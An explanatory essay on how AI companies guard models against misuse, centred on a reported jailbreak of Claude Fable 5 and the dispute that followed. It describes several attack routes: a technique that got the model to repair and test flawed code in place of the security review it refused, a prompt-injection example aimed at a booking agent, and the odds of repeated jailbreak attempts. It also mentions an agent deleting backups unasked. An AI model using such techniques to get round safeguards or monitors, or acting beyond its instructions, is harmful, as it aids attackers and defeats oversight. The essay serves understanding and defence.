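# Can AI models be fully secured against misuse? Jailbreak resistance, limits on capability, and stopping breaches

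## How AI companies try to prevent misuse, and what a jailbreak is

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to help cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Safeguards are the measures AI companies use to try to prevent misuse, from training a model to refuse certain requests to having staff review stored conversations. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get it to do something its safeguards were meant to block. Users have been finding jailbreaks since the early days of ChatGPT, and companies have kept adding safeguards in response.

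Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, the field's term for knowledge that can serve good or bad ends. A programmer who asks a model to find security holes in software may want to fix them or use them to break in, and the request can be worded the same way in either case. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists have to make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. A company that blocked all such requests would keep people who defend computers and develop medicines from using its model for that work.

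### The path of a request

Suppose the owner of an online shop pastes the code for the shop's login page into a chatbot and asks for a list of security flaws. The chatbot is a hosted model, meaning it runs on its developer's computers or a cloud company's. Several checks take place before the owner sees an answer.

The first safeguard is the user's account, which gives the company some information about who is asking and which the company can close. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its reasons for banning an account, and TechRadar reported that Anthropic would ask for a passport or other government identity document before opening "certain capabilities". A company can also change later checks based on what it knows about an account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of the GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter setting for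 accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, under which the model refuses a broader range of requests.

The shop owner's text then goes to a classifier, a smaller automated system separate from the model that writes the answers. It checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Anthropic's biology classifier is based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and what to let through. Staff develop training data from the rules, train the classifier on it and test the result. To make the classifier block more or less, they rewrite the rules and retrain it.

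Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money. They should also block high-risk dual use, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. Security professionals do this every day with permission, but Anthropic expects to keep blocking it until it has better ways to identify them. Benign requests, such as ordinary debugging or studying for a security certificate, should go through. The login page probably belongs to the remaining group, low-risk dual use, which includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them.

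It does so to leave a safety margin. A classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative), and a company that shifts the line to catch more harmful requests will also block more harmless ones. Anthropic places the line so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. If an attacker makes a harmful request look somewhat more innocent than it is, the classifier may then still block it, though it may also block the shop owner's request.

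When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker Claude model answer the requests that the classifiers blocked, and it told users when this happened. The shop owner would still get a list of flaws, though it might be shorter.

If the classifier lets a request through, the request goes to the main model, which developers have trained with examples and feedback until it tends to decline dangerous requests and help with the rest. The model learns this tendency from training and contains no coded list of forbidden topics. Unusual wording can get it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

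Another classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway, which helps when an innocent-looking question draws out a dangerous reply. OpenAI has also added what it calls activation classifiers. These look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, so they do not depend on the text alone.

Anthropic also checks for misuse after a model has answered. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company by default stores requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days. Automated systems search these records for signs of harm. Staff can read the conversations only through controlled routes, such as when an automated system flags one. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers has access, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

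The record exists because some misuse can't be seen in a single exchange. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A question about one shop's login page means very little, but the same question about four hundred shops, from a handful of accounts opened that week, would deserve a look. Many businesses have confidentiality duties that make storing such records awkward, so Anthropic is offering them a system in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer's staff receive the warnings. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the type of activity behind an alert but does not see the conversation.

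Engineers call this layering defence in depth. It combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must defeat all of them. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, independently of one another. All three would then miss the same request only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a disguise that fools the classifier may well fool the model too, and the combined miss rate would then be higher. The attacker can also try again. At one chance in a thousand per attempt, the probability of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Closing accounts and searching records therefore help prevent misuse as well as punish it, because they limit how many attempts anyone gets.

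### Misuse, prompt injection and unprompted misbehaviour

In misuse, the attacker is the user, meaning whoever is typing, even if someone else owns the account. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party places instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The term applies mostly to AI agents, which are models that act on someone's behalf by browsing the web, reading mail or running programs. For example, a hotel could add an instruction to its web page for AI assistants to book its most expensive room. A traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest bed in town would then get a suite. A classifier that checked the traveller's request for bad intentions would miss the attack, because the request is harmless.

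A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. An agent told to free up space on a computer might delete the only backup of the family photographs. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers and users intend. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two separate pathways to severe cyber harm. It relies mainly on training to prevent unauthorised actions, backed by monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model reports on prompt injection separately from both.

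The same safeguard can work against different causes of harm. A monitor that stops an agent from breaking into a server is useful whether the attempt was caused by a criminal, a planted instruction or the model's own error. Refusal training covers fewer cases because it works on requests, and a misaligned action may occur without a harmful request.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they let a user do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published at the end of a dispute with the US government over one reported jailbreak, divides them into minor, narrow harmful, and universal jailbreaks.

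For example, a society of stage magicians might run a public chatbot with safeguards meant to keep it from explaining how tricks work. As a precaution, the society also blocks questions about the history of magic, since an answer might accidentally reveal a method.

- **Minor.** A visitor finds a wording that gets the chatbot to tell when a magician first sawed an assistant in half on stage. The safeguards should have blocked the question and did not, so this is a jailbreak. But the answer lies inside the safety margin, and no secret has got out. In Anthropic's scheme a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach into ambiguous territory as well, though never into the behaviour that the safeguards chiefly exist to stop.
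- **Narrow.** Another visitor gets the chatbot to explain one card trick. The same approach fails with every other trick. A real secret is out, but only that one.
- **Universal.** A visitor finds a single technique that makes the chatbot explain any trick at all, from coins to levitation.

Anthropic has defined a universal jailbreak in two ways. The redeployment post describes a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". A footnote to Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 describes a prompt, script or harness (software that operates the model for the user) that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". The second definition is stricter, because a technique that unblocked one whole class of harmful behaviours but left the safeguards working for another would meet only the first. "Universal" usually has the weaker meaning, so a claim that a model has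 no known universal jailbreak depends on which class the testers had in mind.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm tends to take many steps. An attacker who needs ten kinds of help gains little from a jailbreak that provides only one, and must still look for ways to get the other nine. Each search takes time and gives the company another chance to notice.

The danger of a jailbreak depends on more than its breadth. A draft severity scale from Anthropic also scores how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, how easily other people could get hold of it, and its "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. A jailbreak with no uplift gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. The draft gives the example of the software vulnerability Log4Shell. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021,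 when, by assumption, no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as severe. A jailbreak that led a model to find it today would rate zero, because every scanner detects it.

The scale does not cover some tricks that people play on chatbots, such as getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it before a conversation begins. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes the instructions itself.

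### Hosted and open-weight models

Refusal training is the only check on the shop owner's request that is part of the model. The account, the classifiers and the stored record belong to the service around it. A company that hosts its model can retrain a classifier when someone reports a new jailbreak, close an account in the middle of an attack, or withdraw the model from everyone.

None of that works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its answers). The developer cannot recall the copies, and people who run them on their own computers need no account and leave no record with the developer. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but a user can remove it by training the model further. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) adds that attackers can test such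 a model for as long as they like without fear of a ban, teach it dangerous material it did not know, and practise on it for attacks on hosted models.

The same open-weight model can be used with or without safeguards. A cloud company may host it behind a full set of classifiers that apply to all its customers, but anyone can avoid them by downloading the model and running it themselves.

### Three answers to the problem

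AI companies combine three approaches to misuse. The first is to keep dangerous capabilities in the model but block access to them with better refusals and classifiers, and perhaps with some secrecy about how these work. The second is capability limitation, which means reducing what a system knows, what it may do or who may use it, instead of relying on it to refuse. A jailbreak cannot extract virology that the model never learned. Restricting who may use a model, however, leaves its knowledge intact. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that everyone can use as Fable, with strong safeguards, and that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use as Mythos. The third approach is to expect breaches, in which misuse gets past the safeguards, and to build systems that let people notice and stop a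 breach before it does much harm. Companies cannot combine all three equally well for every model, because noticing and stopping a breach requires some control over the computer on which the model runs, and the developer of an open-weight model has given up that control.

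## What "unjailbreakable" would mean: the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because of a single reported jailbreak. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and how resistant to jailbreaks a public model should be expected to be. "Unjailbreakable" can mean at least four different things, and the dispute mixed several of them.

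### The suspension and the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners working on cyber defence. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

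On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had received no earlier sign that the government saw a national security problem.

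At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. US export rules treat giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export even when that person lives in the country, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

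On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

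A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses. In one case, Fable 5 also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's concerns centred on such "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them who spoke to Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Security teams write proofs of concept to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch closes it, while an attacker can use one as the starting point for a break-in.

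Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find these flaws without any jailbreak.

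Moussouris agreed that other models could do the same. So did Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. Neither was neutral, since Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer and Stamos was organising an open letter against the controls. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, written during the suspension, that outsiders still had to verify the technical claims. He thought Anthropic was probably telling the truth, because a false claim would have ruined its credibility, but he expected some company would one day call a dangerous jailbreak harmless.

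Anthropic described what the jailbreak had released as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That is a little generous by the categories the company published after the model's return. Finding and repairing flaws fits the description, but exploit development is in the high-risk group that the classifiers are supposed to block. The exploit demonstration was therefore closer to what the safeguards are meant to stop than Anthropic implied, even if a small model could have written it too.

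### "Fix this one" and "allow none"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic patched the flaw. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that he found it hard to see how a jailbreak that let people operate such a weapon could not be serious.

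WIRED reported that officials made a much broader demand, for guardrails that could not be bypassed. It also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had found ways to disable some of the existing ones.

A company can meet the demand that Sacks described by collecting examples of the technique, retraining a classifier on them and measuring how often the technique still works. No company could show that it had met the demand in WIRED's report, because one undiscovered prompt would fail it. If the government had held to that standard, it would have had no grounds for letting Fable 5 return. But it lifted the controls after a targeted fix, and on the same day Anthropic said publicly that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

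Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the suspension, mostly argues against the broader demand. The company suspected that no developer could yet achieve perfect resistance. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry had narrow jailbreaks and that people would probably find universal ones in time. Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Treating a narrow jailbreak as sufficient reason to recall a model, the company argued, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every leading company.

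This is a good argument against "allow none", but it does not address Sacks's request for a single fix. Anthropic replied to him that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the episode by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

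The two sides also measured the danger differently. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. On that view, the danger depends on how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed completely, and even a small failure is worrying because it may be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic judged the danger by what this particular failure had released, and it expected most jailbreaks to get no further than the classifiers' safety margin.

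Officials had some reason for caution in the first days, since they had one report of a bypass and could not yet know how widely the technique would work. Any separate NSA findings would have added to the concern, and Anthropic's tests of weaker models covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The news outlet Semafor also reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. If it did play a part, changing Fable 5's classifiers would not have addressed it.

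Moussouris objected even to the narrow demand. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the requests that produced it were defensive. People who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model that could no longer help an attacker this way would also be worse at helping defenders. The open letter that Stamos organised made a similar case, and nearly 150 security professionals signed it.

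### What the retrained classifier achieved

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases the model may still answer, though without enough detail to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's red team had worked with Anthropic on the improvements and that the new version did not give adversaries significant new capabilities.

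The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She expected the burden to fall hardest on organisations that need AI's help most but will never qualify for access to Mythos. Her original prediction was about half right, since Anthropic did manage to block the technique but made defenders' work harder. Anthropic's post gives no false-positive rate from before or after the change, so it is hard to tell how much harder.

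The security benefit is also uncertain. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The fix would help more with vulnerabilities that Fable 5 could find but Opus 4.8 would miss.

### Four meanings of "unjailbreakable"

A model might be called unjailbreakable because:

- no prompt ever gets past its safeguards;
- a whole campaign of attempts rarely succeeds;
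- a successful jailbreak costs more than it is worth to the attacker;
- a successful jailbreak gives the attacker little that other tools do not.

The demand in WIRED's report corresponds to the claim that no prompt can ever jailbreak the model. Testing that claim requires an exact rule for what the system should block, and Amazon's finding shows how hard such a rule is to write. A system that must never help an attacker look for flaws must also refuse a maintainer who sends the same code and request. A chatbot that refused every request would meet the standard, but it would be useless.

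Testing cannot prove that a model is unjailbreakable, though a single successful jailbreak can disprove it. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about one in a thousand. But if the chance were only just below that, an attacker who also made 3,000 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once.

### The odds over a campaign

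Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *Q* the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*Q*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*Q*

With *p* = 0.001 and *Q* = 3,000, this comes to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A program sending one request every thirty seconds would make all 3,000 attempts in 25 hours. To reduce the attacker's chance of success over those attempts to 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut *p* to about one in 300,000.

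If each independent attempt has a small probability *p* of success, an attacker needs roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If Anthropic's new classifier stopped exactly 99 per cent of attempts with Amazon's technique, about 300 attempts would give an attacker that chance of getting at least one answer through. It therefore matters whether the answers that get through are as unhelpful as Anthropic says.

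Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes measured values of *p* in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026 tests of requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51 per cent against the OpenAI model and 95 per cent against Google's.

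Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. A classifier that blocks a request will probably block a slightly reworded copy too. In an extreme case, suppose attackers know a thousand techniques, of which one always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks a technique at random has a one in a thousand chance of success, so *p* is 0.001. Repeating that technique 3,000 times leaves the chance at one in a thousand, although the formula gives 95 per cent. Someone who tries each technique once is certain to succeed within a thousand attempts.

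Attackers can also learn from a refusal which part of a request triggered it, so *p* may rise as a campaign goes on. When one person finds a jailbreak and posts it online, *p* may be close to 1 for everyone who copies it until the developer responds.

The developer can reduce the attacker's chance of success by closing accounts, which limits *Q*, and by retraining classifiers on the attempts it detects, which lowers *p*. If an attacker who plans 3,000 attempts is banned after the fortieth, the chance of success is only about 4 per cent at *p* = 0.001, provided that the attacker cannot open another account.

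### What a jailbreak costs and what it yields

The campaign formula also gives a rough price for a jailbreak. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 1/*p* of them to succeed once. If each attempt costs $2 in fees and labour and *p* is 0.001, the expected cost is $2,000. That is too much for someone who hopes to gain $500, but not for a ransomware gang that expects a million-dollar payment. A model can therefore be unjailbreakable in this sense for one attacker and not for another.

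FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures jailbreak resistance by cost. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking those two would cost more than the testers spent, but the tests do not establish how much more.

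Anthropic set a goal of this kind for Fable 5. It wanted any jailbreak to be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and it relied on monitoring to catch the rest. The weakness of a cost standard is that a jailbreak can be shared once someone has paid to develop it. If a skilled team spends $100,000 on a jailbreak and publishes it, and the developer is slow to react, the next user pays almost nothing. The expense also may not deter a hostile government.

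Under the remaining meaning, jailbreaks can succeed often and easily as long as they yield little uplift. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June was that although the jailbreak worked, weaker models offered the same help. The argument is reasonable, because blocking one source of help does little good when the attacker can turn to another. But it depends on other companies' models as much as on Fable 5, so it can become true without any improvement in safeguards. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Once they do, a jailbreak that was dangerous in June will yield no uplift.

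Measuring uplift against rival products can also understate the risk. Suppose two companies release equally powerful, easily jailbroken models on the same day. Each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other already offers, although attackers are much better off than they were the day before. The Amazon case largely avoids this problem because the comparison included older and smaller models. The problem would be harder to avoid in a dispute over something that only the newest models can do.

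### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get an initial level.

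Anthropic's post does not work through the Amazon finding, but the public accounts allow a rough attempt.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | More than one flaw, but mostly one kind of task |
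| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | A simple request, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Very easily, since it resembles an everyday request and the press described it |

The finding would score high on discoverability and perhaps moderately on breadth and ease of weaponization. Those scores would not count, because a finding with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. An assessor who thought Fable 5 had found the flaws faster or more reliably than weaker models, and so credited even a small capability gain, would have to include the other scores and could reach a noticeably higher level. The rating therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models.

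Assessors may raise the initial level but not lower it. One listed reason for raising it is that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris's claim that nobody could fix the behaviour without weakening the model would fit that description, although she made it to show that the finding was harmless. The draft does not specify whether assessors may also raise a finding whose scoring stopped at zero.

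The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which large AI developers work together on safety, has now taken up the idea. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed its members in June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November the forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Ferreira compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

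The comparison with CVSS had arisen soon after Anthropic published its first proposal. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looked for lessons in two decades of CVSS and two newer systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the near future, and the other system helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Security teams adopted such systems because a severity score alone does not show which of thousands of flaws to fix first. Jailbreak scores may need similar additions, since a moderate jailbreak that criminals are already using can deserve a faster response than a severe one known only to the tester who reported it.

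A shared scale also leaves open who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, describes how developers respond when outsiders report jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, the developers dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act. Amazon could take its report to the White House, an option few independent researchers have.

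## Security through obscurity: does secrecy about safeguards protect them?

AI companies disclose some details of their safeguards and keep others secret. For example, Anthropic publishes a long list of the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block, but does not say how suspicious a request must look before they block it.

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a defence works or what lies behind it, as when someone hides cash under the floorboards. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) notes that people sometimes use the phrase more narrowly, for cases where secrecy is the main protection. A bank that has a strong vault and also keeps its guards' rota private would not count in the narrower sense.

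### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow it have to assume that the enemy already has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

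A key is also a secret, but a much easier one to manage. It is small, and an army that loses one can generate another and keep using the same machines. If the army depends on a secret design, the capture of one machine may force it to replace them all.

Cryptographers can also calculate the strength of a key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one. This estimate holds only if the attacker has no shortcut, and cryptographers become more confident that none exists by publishing their designs and letting rivals attack them.

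### Looking for the key in an AI safeguard

A cipher's key separates people who may read a message from those who may not. A public chatbot has no equivalent, because attackers use the same interface as everyone else. An account password only controls who may talk to the model, and the attacker usually has one.

A jailbreak is the closest thing an AI system has to a cipher's key, since it is text that gets past the safeguards, but nobody chose it. Unlike a cipher's designer, who knows how many keys an attacker would have to search, an AI developer cannot count the prompts that would work, so it has to estimate the safeguards' strength by testing.

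*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) claims that language models violate Kerckhoffs's principle because they are mostly black boxes. That confuses secrecy with lack of understanding. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every number in it, yet nobody fully understands how those numbers produce its answers. This lack of understanding still matters, because it is one reason nobody can calculate how strong a safeguard is.

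Companies keep several kinds of secret about their models and safeguards, and some would do much more damage than others if they got out.

| Secret | What attackers would gain from it | Could the company replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's weights | A copy they could run without classifiers or account checks, and whose refusals they could train away | No, because a new model would not recall the copies |
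| Classifier's weights | A way to test disguises in private, with no risk of a ban | Yes, by retraining, though the new version may share many of the old one's blind spots |
| Classifier's rules | A better idea of where the borderline lies | Partly, since the company will still want to block the same harms |
| Classifier's threshold | Little, unless they can also see the scores it gives to requests | Yes, quickly, but a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests |
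| Classifier's training data | Examples of the disguises it has learned to catch, and hints about those it has not | Partly, since staff can add examples but cannot take back the old ones |

The main model's weights are a bad secret by Kerckhoffs's standards, since they are large, expensive to replace and the same for every customer. A company that hosts its model still has to guard the weights, because its other safeguards stop working once somebody runs a copy of the model elsewhere.

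Keeping the classifier's weights secret helps mostly by making account bans effective. An attacker with an exact copy of the classifier could test thousands of disguised requests unobserved, then send only the one that got past it. That request would still have to work on the main model.

The rules are the easiest part of a safeguard to publish. Security professionals can see from Anthropic's list that exploit development is off limits, and critics can argue about whether it should be. Attackers learn little from the list, because anyone could guess that the classifiers are supposed to block ransomware.

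Inside knowledge seems to help people find flaws. The law firm Burges Salmon describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deep, non-public access to OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The testers could use versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes in response. An attacker with the same access would presumably have found some of them too. The firm's summary includes no comparison with a team that lacked this access, so it is hard to say how much the access helped.

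### Is refusal training a form of obscurity?

Some critics would go further and say that refusal training is itself security through obscurity. The argument has four steps:

1. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model.
2. An attacker who finds the right wording can get it out.
3. The protection therefore lasts only while attackers do not know that wording.
4. Protection that depends on attackers' ignorance is security through obscurity.

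The opening premise is largely correct, but little follows from it, because a locked safe also leaves the money inside. A burglar who learns all about the safe still needs time to open it, whereas a hole under the floorboards protects the money only until he learns about it.

Refusal training relies only partly on secrecy. A user may know that a model can write ransomware, and may have read papers on how developers train models to refuse, but a plain request will still usually fail, whereas a hiding place stops working once people know where it is. But someone with a working jailbreak meets very little resistance, and someone with the weights can permanently remove the refusals.

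The third step also applies to classifiers. The right wording can get past a classifier even if it couldn't explain how to make a weapon. The charge of security through obscurity is therefore about undiscovered failures, and it would apply to any filter that has them. Only removing the knowledge from the model would avoid it.

Another reply is that making entry harder is real protection. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and those minutes matter if a guard is on the way. Anthropic relies on the same reasoning when it aims to make jailbreaks difficult, since it does not expect to prevent them all. The comparison is limited because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while thousands of people can copy one jailbreak.

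The value of the delay that secrecy provides depends on whether anything outside the model monitors its use. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave distinguishes refusal training from such monitors. In Gleave's experience, testers can usually jailbreak the model but find it very hard to keep the harmful subject out of its responses, so a monitor has something to detect. An open-weight model that someone runs at home has no such monitor, so the objection that its safeguards rely on obscurity is much more serious.

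### What experience with software can teach

Hall and colleagues draw on security researchers' long campaign against companies that hid how their products worked. They argue that relying on obscurity is risky at best and creates a false sense of security at worst. Their alternative is security by transparency, a general approach that does not require a company to disclose every detail. The paper is about the lessons of this experience for AI transparency, so it does not show that publishing a particular classifier would make it harder to defeat.

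One argument for openness is that it attracts honest people to look for flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this argument mathematically. Hackers choose which system to examine, and a closed system is harder to examine than an open one. Honest hackers report what they find, while criminals exploit or sell it and usually gain more. A hacker's chance of being the first to find a flaw depends on skill, which the model assumes is distributed the same way in both groups.

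Suppose an honest hacker would earn $5,000 for a flaw and a criminal would earn $100,000, and each has a one in ten chance of finding it first. Their expected rewards are $500 and $10,000. If examining a closed system costs $2,000, only the criminal will do it. If examining an open system costs nothing, both will.

Each additional hacker who examines a system also lowers everyone else's chance of finding a flaw first. Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, honest ones are more likely to find a flaw first in an open system than in a closed one, and criminals are less likely to. The result requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

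In this model, "open" includes paying people who report flaws and promising not to sue them, as well as publishing a design. An AI company could get some of the benefit of openness while keeping its classifier's weights secret. It could also lose some of that benefit by making honest testers apply for permission, sign agreements and risk a ban, since criminals will ignore such restrictions.

The model assumes that honest hackers try to get flaws fixed, but it does not cover what happens after someone finds one. The analogy between software and AI is weaker here. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting the faulty lines of code, but a jailbreak usually has no such lines to correct, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights that also produce the AI model's useful answers. The classifier that Anthropic retrained after Amazon's report, for example, sits outside the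 AI model and leaves its underlying ability in place.

Software researchers often keep a flaw quiet for about 90 days while the vendor fixes it, then publish the details so that others can learn from them. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, Kaufman (2023) thinks this has worked very well for computers but would be a bad custom for biology, which has no vendor to send out a fix. Protection against one biological threat can take years, and a general solution may not exist.

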